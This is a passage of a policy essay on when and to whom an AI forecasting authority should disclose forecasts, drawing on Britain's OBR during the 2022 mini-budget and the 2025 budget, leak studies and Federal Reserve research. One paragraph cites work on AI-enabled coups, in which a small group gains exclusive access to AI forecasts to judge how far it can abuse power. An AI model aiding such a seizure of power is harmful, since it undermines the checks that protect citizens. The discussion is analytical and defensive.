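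A government could design an AI authority's schedule in a similar way. Suppose 30 of every 100 spending plans are affordable, and voters support a plan only if they think it at least 50% likely to be affordable. The law could require the authority to label each plan "affordable" or "unaffordable", using a test lenient enough that all 30 affordable plans and 30 of the 70 unaffordable ones pass. Voters would then support all 60 plans labelled "affordable", because half of them are, and the authority would have published every label on time. If the law required the authority to publish each plan's estimated cost, the government would have less room to influence voters this way, because they could apply their own test.

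People who set a publication schedule in advance know less about whom it will help than an official who has just seen a forecast and must decide when to release it. A party that writes a rule in government may also be bound by it later in opposition. A schedule therefore protects against partisanship better than case-by-case decisions do, especially if changes take effect only after the next election. It gives much less protection against a lasting bias, such as a rule that forecasts must always include the cost of public services but never their results.

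### Adding an exception for emergencies

A strict timetable can be dangerous. If the authority learns on the 20th that a flood is likely next week, and its next bulletin isn't due until the following month, the warning will come too late. Most people would want the law to allow an early release then, but with that exception, silence between bulletins could reflect a decision to withhold a forecast rather than just the schedule.

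Suppose the authority's flood forecast is alarming in 20% of weeks, and the authority releases three-quarters of its alarming forecasts early. Over 1,000 weeks, 200 forecasts are alarming. The authority releases 150 of these early and stays silent in the other 50 weeks, as well as in the 800 weeks with a calm forecast. A resident who hears nothing can therefore put the chance of an alarming forecast at 50 in 850, or about 6%.

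| Share of alarming forecasts that trigger an early release | Probability of an alarming forecast, given silence |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 75% | 6% |
| 95% | 1% |
| All | 0% |

Silence now reassures residents, and more so as the exception becomes more reliable. This is mostly useful, because they can stop worrying in the great majority of silent weeks. But in the 50 weeks when an alarming forecast triggers no release, they may be worse prepared than they would be without the exception. Someone who would move her furniture upstairs at a 20% risk might not do so at 6%.

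An exception that lets the authority publish early only to stop false rumours about sound banks makes its silence about any other bank more alarming. A law could avoid this by requiring the authority to publish early after a public event, such as a bank losing 5% of its deposits in a day, whatever the forecast showed. People could then infer from silence only that the event hadn't happened, which they could check for themselves. But the authority would have to publish even its worst forecasts during bank runs.

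Flood alarms have to be triggered by the forecast itself, because there may be no other sign of danger. The authority could at least announce when there is no alarm. Before an election in the Australian state of Tasmania, the head of the treasury checks whether the budget estimates have changed materially. If they haven't, he or she must publish a notice that there will be no new report, according to the Tasmanian Treasury's *Pre-Election Financial Outlook Report* (2025). An AI authority could likewise publish "no flood alarm" every Monday. People would understand the notice even if they had never heard of the exception for floods, and a missing notice would suggest that the system had broken down.

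The law would also have to define an emergency, and officials may prefer a narrow definition. In the air-pollution case, a senior civil servant argued that the exception for public health was generally meant for unexpected dangers such as contaminated food. Garnham couldn't see why a danger should count for less because the government had long known about it. A numerical threshold would settle some of these arguments in advance. It would also let people infer, when no forecast was published, that the forecast was below the threshold.

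### Sealing a forecast until later

The authority can keep a forecast secret until after an election and then prove what it had predicted beforehand. To do this, it needs a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always produces the same string, but nobody can feasibly recover the text from the string or find a second text that produces the same string.

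1. The authority writes down its forecast, such as "government wins: 30%", and adds a long random number.
2. It calculates the hash of the whole text and publishes only the hash.
3. After the election, it publishes the forecast and the random number.
4. Anyone can calculate the hash again and check that it matches the one published earlier.

The random number is needed because forecasts are easy to guess. If the authority rounded its forecast to a whole percentage, there would be only 101 possibilities. A journalist could hash all of them in a fraction of a second and see which one matched. With a 40-digit random number, nobody could try enough combinations.

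If the hash of an opened forecast matches the one published earlier, this proves that the authority had written the forecast by the time it published the hash and hasn't altered it since. After several elections, voters who suspected bias could compare the opened forecasts with the results. Sealing forecasts also makes the test of skill fairer, because a forecast that nobody has seen can't change the outcome it predicts.

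A match doesn't prove that the forecast was honest. The authority could seal 45% while believing 30%, and a single election result wouldn't expose it. A match also doesn't prove that there was only one forecast. An authority that sealed both 30% and 70% could open whichever looked better after the vote and never mention the other. The law would therefore have to require exactly one sealed forecast per subject and date, and make the authority open all of them on a fixed day. If the authority could choose which ones to open, people would assume that the unopened ones were its mistakes.

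Sealing makes leaks more convincing. The authority can normally deny that a leaked figure is genuine, but if someone leaks a sealed forecast together with its random number, any newspaper can check it against the published hash. The authority would therefore have to guard its random numbers as carefully as its forecasts.

Sealing a forecast also doesn't help people who need the information now. If voters learn only after the election that the authority had correctly costed the tax plan at 2%, they can't use that forecast in deciding how to vote. Sealing suits forecasts that the public can do without until later, so it is a poor fit for the tax forecast.

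### A timetable for the worked case

Suppose a law passed years earlier requires the authority to cost every party's tax plan and publish the results together four weeks before the vote. The election is six weeks away, so voters will hear only the government's figure of 0.5% for another two weeks. Then the authority will publish estimates of 2% for the government's plan and 0.4% for the opposition's, and both parties will have four weeks to dispute them.

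During the two-week wait, the government can campaign on a figure that the authority already believes is wrong, and people who vote early by post won't see the correction in time. An earlier publication date would reduce this problem but would miss plans that parties hadn't yet announced. A party might wait until the day after the deadline to announce an expensive plan. The law could require the authority to list such plans as "not costed", which would tell voters that the party had announced them too late.

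The authority might also find a mistake after publishing. Under Directive No. 3, agencies release unusual corrections as soon as they are ready, and an AI authority would need a similar rule. But the rule should cover only mistakes, not ordinary revisions, because a system that revises its forecasts daily could otherwise publish a "correction" whenever the new figure suited it.

The forecast that the government has a 30% chance of winning should stay off the public timetable. The authority could seal an election forecast every Friday and open them all a week after the vote, whoever was ahead. As long as both camps trusted the rule, they could infer nothing from its silence during the campaign. The law would also have to keep the unconditional deficit forecast off the timetable, because readers could combine it with the costing to work out the 30%.

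A fixed schedule helps least in the case of the weak bank. If the authority published its 10% forecast on a date set long before, nobody could accuse it of bad faith, but the chance of failure would still rise to 14%. The two-band rule would lower that only to about 13%, if depositors reacted to "below 25%" as they would to a published 9%. A ban on publishing forecasts for individual banks, with no exceptions, would keep the risk at 10%, but it would also leave the bank's regulators uninformed unless the law let the authority tell them privately.

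## Giving forecasts only to officials

Under officials-only disclosure, the AI authority gives its forecasts to officials but not the public. The weak bank in the worked case shows why a government might want this. Publishing the forecast of a 10% risk of failure would raise the risk to 14%, and telling nobody would not reduce the risk. A regulator told privately could press the bank to raise money or look for a buyer, while depositors carried on as before.

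Suppose this quiet work would halve the risk to 5%, but a leak would undo it and cause the same reaction as publication, raising the risk to 14%. The expected risk is 5% plus nine percentage points times the chance of a leak, so telling the regulator is safer than telling nobody if that chance is below 56%. But depositors might react worse to a leak than to an announcement, because they would wonder what else officials were hiding. If a leak raised the risk to 26%, as a suspicious silence could, the chance of a leak would have to be below 24%.

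That limits how many people the authority can tell. If each person has an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 10% with ten people, 39% with 50 and 63% with 100. To keep that chance below 24%, the authority could tell no more than 27 people.

### Private drafts and frank advice

Defenders of private forecasts also argue that privacy makes advice franker. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), an independent body that produces the official forecasts of the economy and public finances, sends several drafts to the finance minister before each budget. The government uses the drafts to test policies, and the OBR includes the chosen policies in the final version. The OBR does not publish the drafts during this process.

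Robert Chote, the OBR's first chair, defended the arrangement to MPs in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). In some countries the budget watchdog only checks the government's forecasts. Chote said those watchdogs can have much more trouble getting information from ministers than the OBR, which produces the official forecast itself and talks privately with the government while both sides work.

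An AI authority would presumably be as blunt in public as in private, unless its developers had trained it to be tactful. But a minister who asks what would happen if the state cut pensions by 5% reveals that she is considering it, and she might not ask if newspapers would report the question the next day. For an AI authority, the argument that privacy encourages frankness is therefore mainly a reason to keep ministers' questions private, and a weaker reason to withhold a forecast that the authority would have made anyway.

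### The recession forecast of September 2022

On September 6th 2022 Liz Truss became Britain's prime minister and made Kwasi Kwarteng her Chancellor. The OBR had expected a new government to want a forecast quickly and had started work in July without waiting for a request. It sent Kwarteng a draft, dated September 5th, on his first day.

Hughes (2023), the OBR's chair at the time, released the draft ten months later. It forecast that inflation would peak at 13.5% and that the economy would enter a year-long recession at the end of 2022, with GDP falling by 2% in 2023. The government's main borrowing rule required underlying debt to be falling as a share of GDP by 2025-26. The draft put the government's headroom, the margin by which it was on course to meet the rule, at £27.2bn, only slightly less than in March. That figure used energy prices from July and interest rates from mid-August,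 and at the latest market prices the headroom was only £8.8bn.

Truss had promised to reverse one tax rise and cancel another. The BBC's *Treasury refuses to publish UK economic forecast* cites reports that this could cost £30bn. That would have exceeded the government's headroom slightly on the older prices and by about £21bn on the newer ones. The comparison is rough, since the reported cost may not apply to the year the rule covers, but it shows why the choice of prices mattered.

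The OBR also offered to publish an updated forecast, including the effects of new policies, alongside any budget that month. By law it has to publish at least two forecasts a year, and the Chancellor decides when. Kwarteng did not ask for one to accompany the "mini-budget" of tax cuts he announced on September 23rd. The Treasury said it had moved "at immense speed" to help with energy bills and would still publish the usual two forecasts that year.

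The OBR normally wants ten weeks' notice, but it had produced less detailed forecasts at short notice six times in 12 years and told MPs in August that it could do so again, according to Civil Service World. Lack of time is therefore a poor explanation for why Truss's government turned down a forecast that was already under way. Government insiders told the BBC, more believably, that Truss wanted to carry out her campaign promises as fast as possible.

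### How much the missing forecast mattered

The pound fell to a record low against the dollar on the Monday after the mini-budget. The government's borrowing costs rose so sharply that the Bank of England bought government bonds on September 28th. Kwarteng lost his job in mid-October.

Investors had several reasons to sell besides the missing forecast, which many commentators blamed. Kwarteng called his tax cuts the biggest "in generations", and they came on top of help with energy bills that might have cost £150bn. Interest rates were already rising. Pension funds that had borrowed against government bonds then had to sell them as prices fell, which pushed prices down further.

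The timing also suggests that the lack of a forecast was not enough on its own to cause the market falls. By about September 20th, the BBC had reported that Kwarteng had a draft, that the OBR had offered an update and that the Treasury had rejected it. Investors therefore knew that the government was holding back a forecast, but the worst falls came after they heard the policies. The missing forecast may still have made those falls worse, because large tax cuts are more alarming when nobody independent has checked that the government can afford them. Nobody can observe how the markets would have reacted to the same tax cuts with a forecast, so any figure for how much of the damage came from its absence would be a guess.

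Publishing the draft of September 5th would have helped less than publishing the update. The draft left out the mini-budget and the latest help with energy bills, so investors could not have used it to judge how either would affect the public finances. Private research institutes made their own estimates of the effect on public debt. If an AI authority withheld a forecast, readers would find it harder to replace, since they would believe the authority's forecasts to be better than anyone else's.

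### The order to release the draft

On the day of the mini-budget, somebody used Britain's freedom of information law to ask the OBR for its preparatory work. The OBR refused. The dispute went to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces that law, and the ICO's *Decision notice* (2023) sets out both sides' arguments.

The OBR argued that the Treasury and its own forecasters depend on exchanging drafts privately. It said that if a draft might become public, it would feel unable to send sensitive material in the same form, and both the policies and the final forecasts would suffer. It also thought that incomplete drafts would mislead people and that it couldn't explain every difference between drafts. This draft also didn't assess the mini-budget. The OBR published that assessment on November 17th 2022.

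The Commissioner accepted that the OBR needed a private space and gave strong weight to protecting it. But here the exchange had never begun, because the OBR had sent one draft and the Chancellor took it no further. The law also requires the OBR to do its main work "objectively, transparently and impartially", so the Commissioner expected its officials to keep giving candid advice. The Commissioner also trusted readers to notice that a forecast from early September did not cover policies announced three weeks later.

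The Commissioner also considered that a Chancellor may reject the OBR's forecast but must give Parliament his reasons, a duty Kwarteng escaped by never commissioning a forecast. He called the case "finely balanced" and ordered the OBR to release the draft because of the exceptional public interest in how the mini-budget came about.

This precedent is narrow because the Commissioner relied on circumstances he thought unlikely to recur, so he might well have protected an ordinary draft. The order also came in July 2023, too late to help anyone decide whether to support the tax cuts. An AI authority's law would need to specify in advance when private forecasts become public, because a freedom of information dispute can easily outlast an election campaign.

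Parliament dealt with a different part of the problem in the Budget Responsibility Act 2024. Before ministers announce measures costing at least 1% of GDP in a year, the Treasury must now ask the OBR to assess them. If the Treasury doesn't ask, the OBR must tell the House of Commons Treasury Committee and produce an assessment as soon as it can. Temporary emergency measures are exempt. The September draft implies that British GDP was about £2,550bn, so the £30bn of tax cuts would have exceeded the threshold of about £25bn.

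### What the Chancellor knew in November 2025

The 2024 Act makes it hard for a government to announce a large policy without a forecast, but it does not stop ministers from describing a private draft selectively before the OBR publishes the final version. Chancellor Rachel Reeves was accused of doing this a year after the Act passed.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| October 31st | The OBR sends Reeves its final forecast before new policies, with £4.2bn of headroom |
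| November 4th | Reeves warns in a speech that weak productivity will mean lower tax receipts |
| November 13th–14th | News reports say that she will not raise income tax rates after all and credit a better forecast |
| November 26th | Reeves presents her budget |
| November 28th | The OBR gives MPs the headroom figures from its private drafts |

The BBC's *Reeves did not mislead on challenges facing UK ahead of Budget* quotes Reeves's November 4th speech, in which she said that weaker productivity had "consequences for the public finances too, in lower tax receipts". Many people took this as preparation for raising income tax rates, which her party had promised not to do.

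The forecast Reeves already had was better for tax receipts than she suggested. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025) put total receipts in 2029-30 £16bn higher than it had forecast in March, before any new policies, because higher wages and prices, together with frozen tax thresholds, more than offset the effect of weaker productivity. Spending was £22bn higher. The public finances had therefore deteriorated, as Reeves implied, but because of higher spending rather than taxes, which she blamed.

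David Miles, a member of the committee that runs the OBR, defended Reeves in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), saying he did not think it misleading to call the position very challenging. The £4.2bn margin left out about £7bn for welfare cuts that the government had already abandoned, so the true margin was negative. Reeves also wanted much more headroom than before. These are good reasons for raising taxes, but her explanation was still incomplete.

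The reports of mid-November are harder to defend. Richard Hughes, then the OBR's chair, wrote in a letter of November 28th, quoted by the Independent, that the OBR had made no changes after October 31st to its forecast excluding new policies. Miles confirmed that no good news had arrived while newspapers were reporting it. In Parallel Parliament's *Office for Budget Responsibility Forecasts Debate* (2025), Mel Stride, the opposition's finance spokesman, called the explanation given to the press "simply false". Nobody has established who gave it. Government bond prices swung during the month as investors tried to work out what Reeves would do.

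The OBR said nothing in public while this was happening. Miles told MPs that his colleagues had complained to Treasury officials about false impressions in the press but were "not in a position to put them right". An AI authority that advised only officials would be in the same position. It would have let people who stand to gain decide what the public hears, and voters might assume that it agreed with whatever ministers claimed.

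The OBR corrected the record only after the budget, with the Treasury's consent. In a statement quoted in a Reuters report by Bruce, the Treasury welcomed an assurance that this would not become usual practice. Bobby Dean, an MP on the Treasury Committee, asked why MPs couldn't have the figures from every draft once the final forecast was out, and Miles conceded that this might be sensible. Publishing the figures at that point would protect the discussions while they were going on, and a minister tempted to misdescribe a draft would know that MPs would see its figures within weeks.

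Secrecy also failed by accident. On November 26th people outside the OBR opened its final forecast before Reeves began her speech, and Hughes resigned over the mistake on December 1st. The calculation of leaks at the start of this section covers only people who choose to talk, but an AI authority would also have to worry about intruders and badly configured websites.

### Traders who seemed to know the figures

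Markets provide a way to measure leaks that nobody admits to. British ministers, advisers and officials used to see many economic statistics 24 hours before everyone else, so that ministers could prepare their comments. About ten people had early access to the GDP figures in 2006 and about 50 did in 2015. For some statistics, the number exceeded 100. The Office for National Statistics ended the practice on July 1st 2017, and the Bank of England did the same three weeks later.

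Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe (2022), in *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading*, studied the pound-dollar exchange rate around these releases from 2012 to 2019. They measured the surprise in each release by comparing the figure with the median forecast of professional economists. If nobody knew the figure in advance, the pound should not have moved in the direction of the surprise before the release.

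Before the change, the pound did move early for three of the four official statistics that affected the market: consumer prices, retail sales and industrial production. The early movement became clear about half an hour before the release and averaged 42% of the total movement. For example, a fairly large surprise in retail sales (one standard deviation) moved the pound by 0.22%, and 0.10 percentage points of that came before anyone outside government should have known the figure.

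After officials lost early access, the early movement shrank by about 94%. The reaction at release grew by 32%, as one would expect if traders were now learning the news at that moment. Two business surveys by a private company, which officials had never seen in advance, showed no early movement even before the change. Kurov and colleagues also checked that the 2016 Brexit referendum did not explain the result.

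They do not claim to have proved leaks, because they have no evidence about any particular official. Leaks are still the more likely explanation. Some traders may forecast statistics well using newspapers or satellite images, but they would not have lost that skill in July 2017. The GDP figures are a puzzle, because the market did not move before their release although about 50 people had seen them. The period after the change also includes only 30 releases of each statistic.

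The study covers figures that officials held for a single day. Officials might hold an AI authority's forecast of a bank failure for months, which would give them and their friends far longer to sell the bank's shares. Other investors would see the price fall without knowing why, and some would guess that the bank was in trouble. Depositors could then learn of the danger anyway, after insiders had profited from the forecast.

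### How official action reveals a forecast

Officials who keep a forecast secret can still reveal it by acting on it. Economists have studied this at America's central bank, the Federal Reserve, whose staff prepare forecasts for the officials who set interest rates. The bank publishes these forecasts only after about five years.

In *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (2000), Christina and David Romer compared past inflation forecasts by Federal Reserve staff with commercial ones. The staff forecasts were so much more accurate that someone with both should have given the commercial one almost no weight. The Romers also found signs that commercial forecasters raised their inflation predictions after the Federal Reserve raised interest rates. Higher rates ought to reduce inflation, so the forecasters seemed to infer that the Federal Reserve had seen inflation coming.

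Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson (2018), in *High-Frequency Identification of Monetary Non-Neutrality*, looked at interest rates in the 30 minutes around Federal Reserve announcements, a period too short for much other news to affect them. When an announcement pushed rates up unexpectedly, private forecasters became more optimistic about economic growth. Higher rates normally slow growth, so this too looked like an inference about what the Federal Reserve knew.

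Michael Bauer and Eric Swanson argue in *An Alternative Explanation for the "Fed Information Effect"* (2023) that public news could account for the effect. Suppose a strong jobs report comes out a week before the announcement. Private forecasters raise their growth forecasts because of the report, and the Federal Reserve raises rates by more than investors expected for the same reason. The two changes then occur together although nobody has learned anything from the Federal Reserve. When Bauer and Swanson accounted for such news, little evidence of the original effect remained. Other economists have found that the staff's advantage over private forecasters has shrunk since the years that the Romers studied.

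Bauer and Swanson's criticism is convincing for the Federal Reserve, but it would be less reassuring for an AI authority. People can infer little from an official's actions if they think the official knows only what they know, but most people would, by definition, believe that the AI authority knew more.

Depositors can learn a lot about a bank's forecast from whether the regulator inspects it. Suppose 20% of banks have alarming forecasts, and the regulator sends inspectors to 60% of those banks and, for routine reasons, to 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 banks, inspectors visit 120 with alarming forecasts and 40 others, so a depositor who sees inspectors arrive can infer a 75% chance that the bank's forecast is alarming. If no inspectors come, the chance is about 10%.

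The regulator could hide the forecasts by visiting sound banks as often, but it would then have to inspect 480 banks instead of 40. The British used an easier disguise in the Second World War. They sometimes sent a reconnaissance aircraft over a convoy they had already located from decoded messages, so that the enemy would blame the aircraft. A bank regulator might similarly wait for a public excuse to act, such as a poor set of accounts, though it would then act later. Some help can be given without a visible trace, such as the covert loan that Mervyn King would have preferred to give Northern Rock.

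### Ministers are also candidates

Ministers who receive forecasts before an election can use them to campaign as well as to do their jobs, and their opponents don't get the same help.

For example, suppose a prime minister can call an election for either June or October. Public polls give her government a 50% chance of winning in either month, but the AI authority privately forecasts 30% for June and 42% for October. If she sees the forecasts, she will choose October, when her chance of winning is 12 percentage points higher than in June. The opposition can't respond, because it doesn't know why she waited. The authority has changed the government's prospects without telling the public anything, so its silence towards voters hasn't made it neutral in effect. It has also failed Patten's test of neutral treatment, because it gave a valuable service to only one side.

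In Britain, early access already depends on holding office. In October 2024 the OBR planned to publish a review of a forecast made while Jeremy Hunt was Chancellor. Hunt, who had left office that summer, objected to its publication on the same day as the new government's budget. Hughes (2024) cited the sensitivity of some of the information as a reason not to show the report to former ministers before publication. The rule applies equally to all former ministers, but it left Hunt, who had an obvious interest in the report, no time to prepare a reply.

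In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider a much more extreme danger, that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. One risk they identify is exclusive access, in which a few leaders can use AI capabilities that nobody else has. They recommend sharing powerful capabilities among several independent groups, so that each can check the others. An authority that forecasts political crises could also estimate whether soldiers would obey an illegal order, or how many people would protest if the government postponed an election. If only one leader had those forecasts, she could judge how far she could abuse her power without being stopped.

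### Briefing the opposition or a committee

An obvious remedy is for the authority to tell the opposition whatever it tells the government. There is precedent for this in the United States, where presidents have offered intelligence briefings to the main candidates since 1952, and the leaders of both parties in Congress hear about the most sensitive secret operations.

Briefing both parties equally would remove most of the government's advantage, but an election forecast might not stay private for long, because one party would usually want voters to see it. If the authority told both parties that the government had a 30% chance of winning, the opposition might leak the figure to attract donors. If the figure were 70%, the government might leak it instead. The tax forecast could leak too, because the opposition would want voters to know that the government's plan costs four times as much as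 advertised.

Joint briefings should work better for forecasts that no party can easily exploit, such as the risk to a bank. Even then, an opposition leader who knows that the bank is weak and thinks the government is doing too little can't say so without risking a run. Ministers could also use a briefing to keep a critic quiet.

A committee of legislators from several parties could question the authority and compare ministers' public statements with the forecasts. The Treasury Committee did some of this in 2025, but it received the draft forecasts only after the budget. If it had received them when Reeves did, it could have challenged the press reports in mid-November. Such a committee would need the power to publish a forecast that ministers had misrepresented. In many parliaments the governing party has a majority on every committee, so a simple majority vote would leave that decision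 with the government. Requiring a two-thirds majority, or votes from both government and opposition members, would stop either side from releasing only the forecasts that suited it, but it would also let the government block a correction.

Adding recipients also makes leaks more likely. Under the assumptions used earlier, a committee of 11 members with one adviser each would have a 20% chance of leaking a forecast, not counting anyone in government. The authority could reduce the opportunities for leaks by sharing fewer drafts. For one budget, according to the OBR, the Treasury asked to see only the last forecast before new policies, not the earlier versions.

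### Whom to tell about the bank, the tax plan and the election

In the worked case, the AI authority should tell the bank regulator about the 10% risk, because the regulator can act on it and isn't standing for election. Ministers need to know only if the rescue requires public money, and at that point the authority could tell the opposition's finance spokesman too. The regulator should record when it received the forecast and what it did next, and a committee could read that record once the danger had passed.

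Telling only ministers about the tax plan would be worse than telling nobody. They would learn that it costs 2% of GDP but could keep saying 0.5%, and they would have time to prepare excuses in case an independent economist found the mistake. The authority would know that they were misleading voters but, like the OBR in November 2025, could not correct them. Private costings make sense earlier, while a party is still writing its plan and might drop an idea that proves too expensive. The authority could offer them to every party on the same terms and publish its estimate of the finished plan on the date fixed by law.

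Ministers don't need the 30% election forecast to govern. Civil servants have to prepare for either result, and the officials who run polling stations need an estimate of turnout, not of the winner. The authority should therefore keep the forecast from the government as well as from the public. It should send the Treasury only deficit forecasts that are conditional on the election result, since an unconditional one would reveal the 30%.
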